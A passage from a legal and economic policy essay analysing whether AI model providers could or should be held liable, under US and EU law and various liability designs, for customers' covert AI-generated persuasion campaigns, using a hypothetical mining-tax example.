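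The closest rulings concern fraudulent advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram. A federal judge in northern California decided two such cases on the same day in March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that scammers had used a Meta tool that generates more text and images from an advertiser's message. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the judge as finding that the scammers had inspired the new language but that it was "still the creation of Meta". The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge dismissed the case because the scammers alone had made the content.

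In June, less than three months after the Bouck plaintiffs' success, the same judge dismissed their suit. He reasoned that if Meta had helped make the false statements, the claim was really one about securities fraud, which a federal statute barred them from bringing under state law. Another judge in the district followed him in July in two similar cases.

Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told American Banker (*Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*) that he regards both *Bouck* and *Forrest v. Meta* as outliers. *Forrest*, a 2024 ruling, involved similar facts, and the parties in that case are now exchanging evidence. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2026) instead describes judges as increasingly reluctant to dismiss such cases early. Two rulings from one district can support either reading, especially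 since both judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) finds the lower courts divided. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendations to a child, while a California trial court found that a platform does not lose its immunity by using AI to moderate posts. Neither case involved a company that only supplies text. Meta generated the advertisements and showed them to the victims, whereas a model provider sends its text to a customer, who decides whether to post it. That makes the provider look less like a publisher, so a plaintiff has a weaker claim and the provider needs immunity less.

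Providers have avoided testing in court whether Section 230 gives them immunity. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT wrongly linked him to embezzlement, and OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law without relying on Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI did not want to risk an unfavourable ruling. Congress has not settled the question either. Senator Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI companies the immunity, but Senator Cruz blocked it.

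### Helping a customer the provider suspects

Even if Section 230 does not shield a provider, a plaintiff still needs a legal basis for holding it liable for what its customer did. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the group used their services and had done too little to stop it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim.

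The Court took its test from an older case in which a burglar's partner, who had kept the accounts for his stolen goods, was held liable for a murder he committed during a burglary. Under that test, the person being helped must commit a wrongful act that causes an injury. The defendant must be generally aware of playing a part in unlawful activity and must knowingly give substantial help. Judges then weigh six factors, including the amount of help, how long it lasted and the defendant's state of mind. The Court treated these requirements and factors as a guide to whether the defendant consciously and culpably took part in the wrong. The less help the defendant gave, the stronger the evidence of intent must be.

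The technology companies knew that they played some role in the group's activities, but they had given it only what they gave everyone else. The Court compared them to phone companies whose customers arrange drug deals. It also cited an earlier court's worry that banks could otherwise be liable for all their customers' crimes merely for carrying out routine transactions. The plaintiffs had identified no duty requiring a communications company to cut off customers after discovering that they misused the service.

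The mining campaign's provider did more than those companies, because its model wrote the comments. The reviewer's note also shows awareness. But the provider treated the reseller like any other customer, and the Court was reluctant to punish inaction such as leaving an account open. The Court still left room for liability where a company provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous. It cited a 1943 case about a drug company that kept selling a doctor more morphine than any ordinary practice could need. A provider that assigned an engineer to help the firm manage its fake residents would be more like that drug company.

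The more basic problem for a plaintiff is that the firm may not have committed a legal wrong. Inventing a driller is dishonest but not ordinarily a tort. If the model had instead falsely claimed that a real, named finance minister took a bribe, the minister would have a defamation claim, and what the provider knew would start to matter.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court went further in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices in two years about subscribers who appeared to be sharing music illegally. Cox allowed each subscriber thirteen strikes. Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

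All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Under the majority's rule, a company that provides a service is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent by showing that the company either induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing that users infringe is not enough, even if the company knows which account is involved. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when people use their tools to infringe copyright (*Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026).

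The rule would clearly protect the provider in the mining campaign, because a general-purpose model has many other uses and nobody at the provider encouraged the firm to invent people. But Cox concerns only copyright, where Holland & Knight (2026) thinks it may rule out aiding-and-abetting claims. Trademark law still has a much stricter rule, under which a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying a customer it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa predicts that defendants will use Cox to attack that rule too.

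Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion, which Justice Jackson joined, should worry model providers more than the majority's. She would have kept aiding and abetting as a ground for liability, and would have let courts infer intent when a company knows that its customer is substantially certain to do wrong. In her view, Cox lacked that knowledge because several people share a household connection, and because Cox also sold access to regional internet companies with thousands of subscribers. A model provider that sells through a reseller is in a similar position, except that it can read what the customer asked for, whereas Cox could not tell who was at the computer.

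### The First Amendment and the missing plaintiff

The provider would also argue that the comments are speech protected by the First Amendment. They express opinions about a tax, which are protected as strongly as any speech, and an award of damages can violate the amendment just as a criminal penalty can. The cases on anonymous leaflets would also help the defence.

Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as anyone's speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, which the plaintiffs presented as a defective product. In May 2025, the judge declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's words were speech. A widow suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University argues that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free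 Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

For political comments, the defence can rest on the rights of the mining company, the firm and their readers, so it does not depend on a machine having rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. An American who wants to read a fake driller's opinion of a tax can rely on much the same principle.

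A provider that relies on its own right to speak risks weakening its Section 230 defense, because the more firmly it claims the driller's words as its own, the harder it is to argue that somebody else provided them. The Bouck plaintiffs had the opposite difficulty, since the argument that defeated Meta's immunity later made them lose the case.

Somebody must also be able to sue. A reader who changes her mind about a mining tax has suffered no loss that a court can measure, and may even be glad she changed it. American federal courts require a concrete injury, and a grievance that everybody shares, such as dishonest public debate, generally doesn't qualify. The government could point to lost revenue, but it would have to show that the comments, rather than its own legislators, defeated the tax.

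A 1961 Supreme Court case closely resembles the example. American railroads hired a public relations firm to turn the public and politicians against the trucking industry, and the firm disguised its material as the views of independent citizens and civic groups. Truckers sued under antitrust law. The Court held that the law did not apply to a campaign for legislation, even a deceptive one.

A real resident whose name and photograph the firm had used would have a better claim, and so would someone who lost money because a comment was part of a fraud. They would sue over impersonation or fraud, with the provider as a second defendant.

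Public authorities have little to use against the provider either. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* describes how American prosecutors have pursued foreign operations case by case, through sanctions, money-laundering and foreign-agent laws. The Federal Election Commission's powers cover candidates and their agents. California requires the people who run some automated accounts to disclose that the accounts are automated, but this duty does not fall on the provider. In January 2026 the Justice Department also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission once pursued the AI writing service Rytr over fake reviews, but it deals with deception in commerce.

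Sanctions are an important exception, because a company can face a civil penalty for serving a sanctioned customer even if it did not know who the customer was. If the reseller were under American sanctions, the provider could be liable even if no one had read any of the comments.

### Hosting protection under the Digital Services Act

Now suppose the mine is in an EU country. The Digital Services Act protects a hosting service from liability for what its users store, as long as the service does not know the material is illegal, or removes it promptly after finding out. In a claim for damages, the host also loses this protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. EU countries cannot require hosts to monitor everything their users store.

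Hosting means storing information that a user has provided. A prompt or an uploaded campaign plan fits that description, but the driller does not, because the provider's own system generated him. The protection for hosting therefore probably does not cover text the model generates, though it may cover other parts of a provider's business, such as public pages where customers share their conversations.

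European courts have tended to consider how active a service is. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that eBay could lose its hosting protection if it helped sellers to improve or promote their offers. Writing the offer seems even more active. In 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about who funded the campaign group Campact, and treated the claim as xAI's own. But Grok had posted the claim publicly on X, whereas the mining firm's provider published nothing.

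A provider that loses the protection is liable only if some other law makes the comments illegal, and few laws forbid a person from pretending to be a driller. The EU's political advertising rules might forbid this if the comments count as advertising, though the provider could still claim the exemption for ancillary services. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks such as coordinated manipulation and to give approved researchers access to data. Those duties would fall on the platform where the driller appeared.

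### Articles 5 and 55 of the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act seems at first to apply to this campaign. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers companies that put such systems on the market and those that use them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

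The ban applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The fake residents are deceptive, and a reader might sign a petition because of them, but it is hard to call opposition to a tax a significant harm to the reader or anyone else. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if the residents had assured their neighbours that polluted water was safe to drink.

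Even then, the firm would be the more obvious offender, because it chose the technique. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against prohibited uses they can reasonably foresee. The provider would find it difficult to call this use unforeseeable, given the reviewer's note.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to fall in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. *Regulating AI Agents* observes that the Act gives malicious misuse relatively little attention. The Act leaves most of the detail to the voluntary Code of Practice, which covers harmful manipulation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, require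 changes to it, restrict it or withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

One campaign about one tax is not a systemic risk, so the Commission would be more interested in whether the provider had a working procedure for dealing with such campaigns. A note that nobody acted on for nine months would be poor evidence of such a procedure, particularly if a hundred other files contained similar notes. Article 55 is the existing rule closest to the way regulators penalise banks, because the Commission can fine a provider for inadequate procedures without proving that any reader changed their mind. The people deceived by the campaign would not receive any of the fine.

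If the tax went to a referendum, a tool built to sway voters could count as a high-risk system, which would give its maker heavier duties. But the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027, and the provider of a general-purpose model can say it never intended the model for that use.

### Why the new product liability rules miss a changed opinion

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new directive that makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product.

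The directive compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. It does not cover a changed opinion, or lost tax revenue, since the state is not an individual. Someone driven to a breakdown by a chatbot might have a claim, but a reader it persuaded to vote against her own interests would not.

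The directive also distinguishes software from information. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on painful joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider would argue that a comment about a tax is information too. A plaintiff could answer that the defect lies in the system that wrote the comment, but would still need to show an injury that the directive covers.

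The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove that an AI company was at fault, but abandoned it in 2025.

### Knowledge in platform law and in banking

Most platform law ties a provider's responsibility to particular content. For example, when a copyright owner notifies a platform about a song, the platform can keep its safe harbour by removing it. Under the express terms of American copyright law, a service need not monitor its users to qualify. It must have a policy for cutting off repeat infringers, but courts have held that it has to remove material only once it knows of specific infringements. The EU's hosting rules are similar.

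Congress had a good reason not to penalize services for reviewing what their users post. In 1991 a court cleared CompuServe, an early online service, of liability for a newsletter it had not reviewed. Four years later, another court treated its competitor Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Moderating had therefore increased Prodigy's legal risk. Congress passed Section 230 partly to reverse that result. The Digital Services Act similarly provides that a host does not lose its protection merely by looking for illegal content in good faith.

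Financial law requires a bank to check its customers for suspicious activity. The bank must report activity it had reason to suspect, even if it didn't actually suspect it, so it can be in breach simply because it never checked.

Banks owe their know-your-customer (KYC) duties mainly to the state. American courts have consistently refused to let fraud victims sue a bank simply for breaking the Bank Secrecy Act. A KYC law for AI that copied the banks' duty to check customers, without addressing who may sue over a failure, could leave providers more exposed to lawsuits than banks are.

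### How a KYC duty creates knowledge

At present, a provider can often say truthfully that it did not know what a user was planning. OpenAI made that argument in the Florida State University case, telling the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, Best Law Firms quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT gave him information widely available in public sources.

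The Tumbler Ridge case is harder for OpenAI because the company had flagged the attacker's account. In April 2026, families sued OpenAI for negligence. According to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), they claim the company failed to report the attacker after flagging her account for "gun violence activity and planning". The families would have had much less to cite against a provider that had never scanned its users' conversations.

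A KYC duty would produce the same kind of evidence about persuasion campaigns. Suppose the mining firm's provider had to ask whom the firm was working for, compare the answer with the prompts, and record any suspicion. By the end of the year, the provider's file might contain the mining company's name, a false declaration about the audience, and the reviewer's note. The provider could then not easily blame the reseller. Under Justice Sotomayor's approach, such a file could show that the provider knew this particular customer was substantially certain to continue the campaign.

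The due diligence records a bank keeps to protect itself can be used against it in court. In 2012 a Miami jury ordered TD Bank to pay $67 million to investors in a Ponzi scheme run by one of its customers, the lawyer Scott Rothstein. The bank's due diligence form on Rothstein became some of the most damaging evidence against it. The original was labelled "high risk", but the copy the bank gave the investors lacked that label, and the judge penalised the bank by treating its actual knowledge of the fraud as proved.

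A statutory know-your-customer duty could affect a provider's liability regardless of what its customer file contains. In Twitter v. Taamneh, the Supreme Court suggested that the plaintiffs might have had a stronger case if some independent duty had required the platforms to act. But it added that breaching such a duty still would not turn distant inaction into knowing and substantial assistance, so a plaintiff would be more likely to argue negligence. Many American states let a jury treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, unless the legislature has said otherwise.

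Courts have also not settled whether a company knows what only its software has detected. In Bouck, Meta argued that because its review was automated, it did not know the advertisements were fraudulent. The judge called that argument "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman thinks the question of when a machine's detection counts as knowledge deserved more careful treatment. Baran and colleagues think a plaintiff would probably need more than a routine review reveals.

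Whether a flag counts as knowledge could affect many innocent customers, because most flags are false alarms. If every flag counted, the provider's safest course would be to close all the flagged accounts without anyone reviewing them first.

A provider could also respond by learning less, for example by deleting logs sooner, using fewer reviewers or discouraging them from writing notes. The doctrine of wilful blindness limits this only narrowly. In patent law, for example, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant believed something was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it, so a poor monitoring system alone is not enough.

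Knowing the customer can reduce exposure too. A wronged resident who can find the communications firm has less reason to sue the model provider. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare banks' identity rules with the task of tying each action by an AI system to a responsible person. They argue that the law cannot hold that person to account until the link has been made. A provider with good customer records can also show that it asked sensible questions and acted on the answers. The mining firm's provider could not show this because it had done neither.

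### The mining campaign under each doctrine

The table assumes that the comments express opinions about the tax and neither defame nor impersonate a real person.

| Doctrine | What someone must prove | Likely result for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230, as a defence | The provider must show that somebody else supplied the text | Doubtful for the invented driller; strong for comments that the firm wrote and the model only corrected |
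| Aiding and abetting, under Taamneh | A wrongful act, awareness of a role in it, and knowing, substantial help | Not liable, because there is probably no underlying tort |
| Contributory copyright infringement, under Cox | Infringement that the provider induced or tailored its service to | Not liable, even if the firm copied protected text |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a breach of it, and a resulting injury | Not liable today; a KYC statute could help to establish the duty, but not the injury |
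| First Amendment, as a defence | The provider must show that the claim penalises protected speech | Strong, whoever the speaker is |
| Digital Services Act hosting protection, as a defence | The provider must show that it stored a user's information without knowing it was illegal, or removed it promptly | Probably unavailable for generated text, but the comments are probably legal anyway |
| AI Act, Article 5 | A deceptive technique that distorts a decision and is likely to cause significant harm | Probably no breach |
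| AI Act, Article 55 | Failure to assess or reduce systemic risks | No fine for this campaign alone; possible if the provider routinely ignored such notes |
| EU product liability | A defect that caused an individual's injury, property damage or data loss | Not liable |

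## Choosing what the provider must answer for

The mining firm's provider had a written warning from its own reviewer for nine months, yet it would probably owe nothing. To change that, a legislature has to decide whether the provider should answer for its own procedures, for continuing to serve a suspicious customer, or for the campaign itself. It has five main designs to choose from.

| Design | Who must prove what | Is proof of harm necessary? |
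|---|---|---|
| Liability for an inadequate KYC programme | A regulator proves that the provider lacked a required procedure or did not follow it | No |
| Liability for continued service after a warning | A regulator or victim proves the campaign, the provider's knowledge or a specific warning, and that the provider still served the customer after a deadline | Only if a victim wants damages |
| Negligence | A victim proves that a reasonable provider would have done more, and that this would have prevented the victim's loss | Yes |
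| Strict liability | A victim proves that the campaign used the provider's model and caused a loss, however careful the provider was | Yes |
| Safe harbour | The provider proves that it carried out specified KYC steps, which defeats a claim under one of the other designs | Depends on the claim |

A safe harbour only protects a provider from liability that some other rule creates. Providers currently face hardly any liability for persuasion campaigns, so a safe harbour would give them little reason to check their customers unless the legislature first created that liability.

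Negligence and strict liability both require a measurable loss, and a changed opinion is not one. A legislature that wanted to use either would have to set a fixed sum per campaign or let a public agency sue on everyone's behalf.

### When it makes sense to hold a gatekeeper liable

A gatekeeper is someone who could stop another person's wrongdoing by refusing to help. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise gatekeepers who fail to do so. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applies his four conditions to the internet:

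1. Practicable penalties cannot deter serious misconduct.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. They can prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have.
4. The law can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Direct penalties often fail against operators abroad. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) cites American charges against Russian companies over online election interference, which prosecutors dropped because the companies faced no meaningful punishment even if they lost. But a French regulator can fine a French advertising agency as easily as it can fine an AI company. Kraakman also assumes that there is serious misconduct to deter, but many covert campaigns are legal. It would be odd to punish the provider for helping the mining company without punishing the company itself. A legislature should therefore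 first prohibit the campaigns it objects to, as far as its constitution allows, and punish the sponsors it can reach.

Providers have little incentive of their own to stop deceptive campaigns, because the people deceived are mostly not their customers. Spier and Van Loo call such victims "involuntary bystanders" and think the case for liability is strongest when they are harmed. A company that sells an unsafe product may lose buyers, but a provider loses nothing when a stranger believes text it sold to a covert contractor. Anthropic and OpenAI do already look for such campaigns and publish what they find, but voluntary effort can disappear quickly. Twitter cut its content moderation sharply after Elon Musk bought it in 2022.

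Providers fit the condition of reliable prevention worst, since an operator can switch to an open-weight model. Zittrain describes a similar problem with music piracy. The file-sharing company Grokster lost in the Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling made no practical difference to the distribution of such software, and newer versions had no central company to sue. A KYC duty has the same weakness against a state with its own servers, though less so against contractors who prefer hosted models.

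Whether a provider can afford detection depends on the role it is given. Kraakman distinguishes bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who watch a client closely over time, and whistleblowers, who alert the authorities. A provider can act as a bouncer fairly cheaply by checking a company's registration. Acting as a chaperone is harder because a provider has thousands of business customers it has never met, whereas an accountant may know a client's business well.

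Tuch (2017) argues in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeeper liability is worthwhile only if it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is very hard to prove. For model providers, the evidence supports a modest duty more strongly than an expensive one.

### When a provider checks, and when it refuses everyone

The following example uses invented figures to show how a provider's choice changes with the penalty. The customers in the example want bulk access for campaign work, so covert operators are much more common among them than among ordinary users.

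- **Customers:** 990 lawful campaigners and 10 covert operators.
- **Value of service:** the provider earns $2,000 a year from each customer, and each lawful customer gains $3,000 beyond what it pays.
- **Compliance cost:** a KYC check costs $300 per customer.
- **Accuracy:** the check stops 8 of the 10 operators and wrongly refuses 20 lawful customers.
- **Harm:** each covert campaign that goes ahead does $1 million of damage.
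- **Chance of being caught:** the authorities trace one campaign in ten to the provider.

Suppose the provider is strictly liable. Let x be the expected penalty for each covert campaign it serves, meaning the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Its yearly profit is then:

- without checks: 1,000 × $2,000 − 10x = $2,000,000 − 10x
- with checks: 972 × $2,000 − 1,000 × $300 − 2x = $1,644,000 − 2x
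- if it refuses all campaign customers: $0

| Penalty per traced campaign | Expected penalty (x) | Profit without checks | Profit with checks | Provider's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $1,700,000 | $1,584,000 | Serve everyone unchecked |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,444,000 | Check |
| $10 million | $1 million | −$8,000,000 | −$356,000 | Refuse everyone |

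The provider checks only if the expected penalty is between $44,500 and $822,000. Below that range, paying the occasional penalty is cheaper than checking. Above it, even a careful provider loses money on the two operators it misses, so it turns away all 990 lawful campaigners to avoid those two.

A penalty of $1 million, equal to the harm, works here only because the harm is so large. If the authorities traced one campaign in 25 rather than one in ten, the expected penalty would be $40,000 and the provider would stop checking. The usual remedy is to raise the penalty to make up for untraced campaigns. If one campaign in ten is traced, the penalty rises to $10 million, and the provider then refuses everyone.

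Refusing everyone is a bad result for society even if each campaign does $1 million of damage. With checks, the provider's profit and the lawful customers' gains come to $4,554,000. Subtracting the $2 million of harm from the two missed campaigns leaves a net benefit of about $2.6 million, compared with zero if the provider refuses everyone. The provider still refuses because it ignores what its customers gain. It also bears only $40,000 of the $100,000 that the 20 mistaken refusals cost.

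Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, explains excessive blocking by internet providers in the same way. After the band Metallica sued Yale because students were using its network to share music through Napster, Yale blocked Napster. The students got most of the benefit from Napster, so Yale gave up little by blocking it. Spier and Van Loo describe a similar reaction to FOSTA, a 2018 American law that exposed websites to liability for sex trafficking. Some sites removed all related sexual content, legal or not. Political customers also risk being blocked, because they bring in a small part of a large provider's revenue and attract a lot of trouble.

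The provider could raise prices to cover the penalties instead of refusing customers, but that might drive away harmless customers. Spier and Van Loo give the example of a gun manufacturer that sells to hunters and criminals. If criminals are willing to pay more, a price rise drives away the hunters first. A $1,000 surcharge might similarly put off a residents' group, while a contractor with a government client would pay it.

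### Strict liability and scaled-down penalties

Strict liability has two advantages. A court does not have to decide what a reasonable provider would have done, which is difficult when detection methods change every few months. The provider also has a reason to look for better methods than the law requires, because it pays for every campaign it misses.

Advocates of strict liability for AI have mostly proposed it for catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for harms such as mass casualties from a bioweapon. The comparison is with blasting, which can injure bystanders even when done carefully. American courts generally reserve this kind of strict liability for activities that pose a significant risk of physical harm, and posting fifty fake comments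 about a tax does not pose that risk.

A legislature could still reduce the penalty to avoid excessive refusals. Spier and Van Loo suggest setting damages at the harm to victims minus the benefit to other people. In their example, some content does 40 units of harm, gives users 15 units of benefit and earns the platform 30. The content is worth keeping because its total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm, but a platform that had to pay 40 would remove it. Under their formula the platform would pay 25, less than it earns, so it would keep the content. Hamdani also considers reduced penalties but thinks they work only when the provider loses money each time it blocks something. This condition holds when a provider refuses business customers who pay for each request, but much less so when it refuses people using a free chatbot.

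The size of the penalty is hard to set. A wide range of penalties would work in the example above, but a legislature could not tell whether its choice fell within that range without knowing how much harm a campaign does and how many campaigns go undetected, and nobody knows either of these things.

### What a safe harbour changes

If the provider owes nothing for missed campaigns after carrying out the required checks, its profit with checks is $1,644,000, whatever the penalty. It therefore checks whenever the expected penalty exceeds $35,600 and never has to refuse everyone. The $10 million penalty that would have shut out all the lawful campaigners now falls only on providers that do not check. This is a considerable advantage when nobody knows the right penalty.

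*Who Moderates the Moderators?*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, similarly argues that online platforms' immunity should depend on whether they take reasonable steps against illegal conduct.

The safe harbour also removes any reason to do more than the law requires. Suppose an extra $100,000 of investigation would catch one of the two remaining operators. Under strict liability with an expected penalty of $500,000, the provider would spend the money. With a safe harbour, the provider would gain nothing from the extra investigation, even though it would prevent $1 million of harm to society.

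A badly written safe harbour is worse. If the law accepted a $20 online form that catches nobody, the provider would spend $20,000 on forms, keep all its customers and earn $1,980,000, which is $336,000 more than with the real check. All ten campaigns would go ahead. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers who had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* quotes the lawyer Elena Gurevich, who said the bill would reduce liability to "compliance rituals". The bill concerns catastrophes, but her criticism would also apply to a KYC law that required only a policy document. A safe harbour for KYC should depend on results that an inspector can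 test, such as whether the provider turns away test customers with false company details.

Tuch examined a proposal, inspired by anti-money-laundering rules, to give immunity to lawyers, underwriters and other gatekeepers who report suspicious clients. Narrow immunity can leave gatekeepers worse off for reporting, because the report shows that they had seen warning signs, while broad immunity lets them report a client and then stop monitoring it. An AI provider should therefore be immune from liability for making a report, but immune from liability for the customer's campaign only if it keeps reviewing the account and closes it once the evidence is strong enough.

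### Negligence and warnings

A careful provider does not pay under either negligence or a safe harbour, but a safe harbour lists the required steps in advance, while under negligence a court decides after the event what counts as careful. Negligence can adapt to new methods of evasion, and a provider cannot satisfy it by completing a useless form named in a statute. Some uncertainty is tolerable. In the example, if courts wrongly found a careful provider negligent in one case out of five, an expected penalty of $1 million would cost it $400,000 a year, and it would still earn $1,244,000 by checking.

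But lawsuits are an expensive way to enforce a duty. Spier and Van Loo cite studies in which injured people typically received less than half of what defendants paid, with the rest spent on the legal process. They generally favour more liability for platforms, but suggest that the law might make negligence harder to prove for speech about elections, because the benefits of allowing such speech generally outweigh the risk of missing some defamation. A provider facing thousands of claims from people who dislike a political campaign would have good reason to stop serving campaigns.

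Making providers liable only after a warning is less intrusive, because they do not have to search everyone's prompts. It is also easy to defend morally. Women whom a pornography studio had deceived asked Pornhub to remove their videos, and Pornhub left them online. Few people would object to making a company pay for ignoring such requests. For AI, a warning might come from another provider or from a platform that has traced a set of fake accounts.

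The weakness of this design is that a provider owes nothing if it never checks anyone and never receives a warning. In the example, such a provider would earn the full $2 million. Political opponents could also send false warnings to get each other's accounts closed.

In *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability*, Grimmelmann (2023) describes work with the economist Pengfei Zhang that helps explain how a provider would respond. In their model, a platform knows only how likely an item is to be harmful. It can leave the item up, remove it, or pay to investigate. Suppose a warning about a customer worth $2,000 has a 10 percent chance of being right, an investigation costs $3,000, and the expected penalty for ignoring a correct warning is $100,000.

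| Response to the warning | Average result for the provider |
|---|---|
| Keep serving without investigating | $2,000 − 10% × $100,000 = −$8,000 |
| Investigate, and keep the customer if innocent | 90% × $2,000 − $3,000 = −$1,200 |
| Close the account at once | $0 |

The provider closes the account, although nine out of ten such customers are innocent. Investigating would be better for society, because the provider and an innocent customer together gain $5,000 from continued service. The average benefit of investigating is therefore $4,500, while the investigation costs $3,000.

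A law can correct some of this by requiring warnings to include specific evidence and penalising people who knowingly send false ones. Spier and Van Loo also suggest requiring platforms to give users notice and an appeal before removing them. A provider investigating a covert campaign might have to delay the notice, but it could still offer an appeal afterwards.

### Liability for the KYC programme itself

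A regulator can punish inadequate procedures without first finding a campaign. In the example, checking costs the provider $356,000, with $300,000 spent on the checks and $56,000 lost in business. If the regulator inspects the provider one year in four, a fine of more than $1,424,000 for having no proper programme makes checking the cheaper choice. This calculation does not depend on the harm from a campaign or the chance of tracing one, which is a great advantage when both are unknown.

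Huang's University of Chicago dissertation gives another reason not to rely on tracing influence campaigns. If the state catches fewer wrongdoers but punishes each one more severely, gatekeepers whose job is to block wrongdoing have less reason to try, because their own failures also come to light less often. Governments rarely catch covert operators, so a provider's liability should not depend mainly on whether those operators are caught.

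Programme liability also looks most likely to survive current American politics. In March 2026, the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. A fine for failing to identify customers punishes the provider's own conduct, while strict liability for a customer's campaign is close to what the White House wants to prevent. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the boundary is unclear, and that developers could challenge duties of continuous monitoring more easily than narrow, specific requirements. A state might therefore find the identity check easier to defend than the monitoring, even though the check needs monitoring to be useful.

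The main objection is that a provider can keep excellent records and still help many covert campaigns. Inspectors find it easier to count missing forms than to judge whether a reviewer made a sensible decision. Honest customers also pay for the checks, even if no one running a covert campaign ever applies.

Combining programme liability with liability for ignoring a warning would deal with the worst faults of both. The provider would have to look for campaigns and act on what it found. Even with perfect records, the mining firm's provider could owe a fine for leaving the account open until December. Private claims could remain under existing law, with a safe harbour to stop plaintiffs from treating every KYC mistake as proof of negligence.

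### Dividing responsibility along the chain

Economists usually recommend putting liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Ideally that would be the covert operator, who can prevent the harm by stopping. When the law can't reach the operator, the remaining candidates are the businesses that serve it, and the model provider is not always the best placed of these. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (2024) argues that a securities firm with a compliance department can usually prevent violations more cheaply than the developer of a general-purpose model.

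Several businesses can each prevent part of a persuasion campaign. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that in such cases, a party that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. Each business should answer for what it can find out most easily.

| Party | What it can see most easily | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Suspicious prompts and links between accounts | Its own checks, its choice of resellers, and warnings it ignores |
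| Reseller | The customer's identity and, if it asks, the client | Failing to ask, or refusing to answer the provider's questions |
| Application builder | What its software does with the text, such as posting it from many profiles | Checking customers who use those features, and keeping records of their use |
| Social platform | Coordinated accounts and how far their posts spread | Failing to investigate accounts that a provider has identified |

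In the mining case, the reseller would pay a fine if it had never asked whom the firm worked for, and the provider would pay a separate fine for ignoring its reviewer's note. Nobody would have to divide the damage from a single campaign between them. Under strict liability, a court would have to divide it or let the claimant collect the whole amount from whichever company had the most money. That would usually be the provider, which might then stop dealing with resellers.

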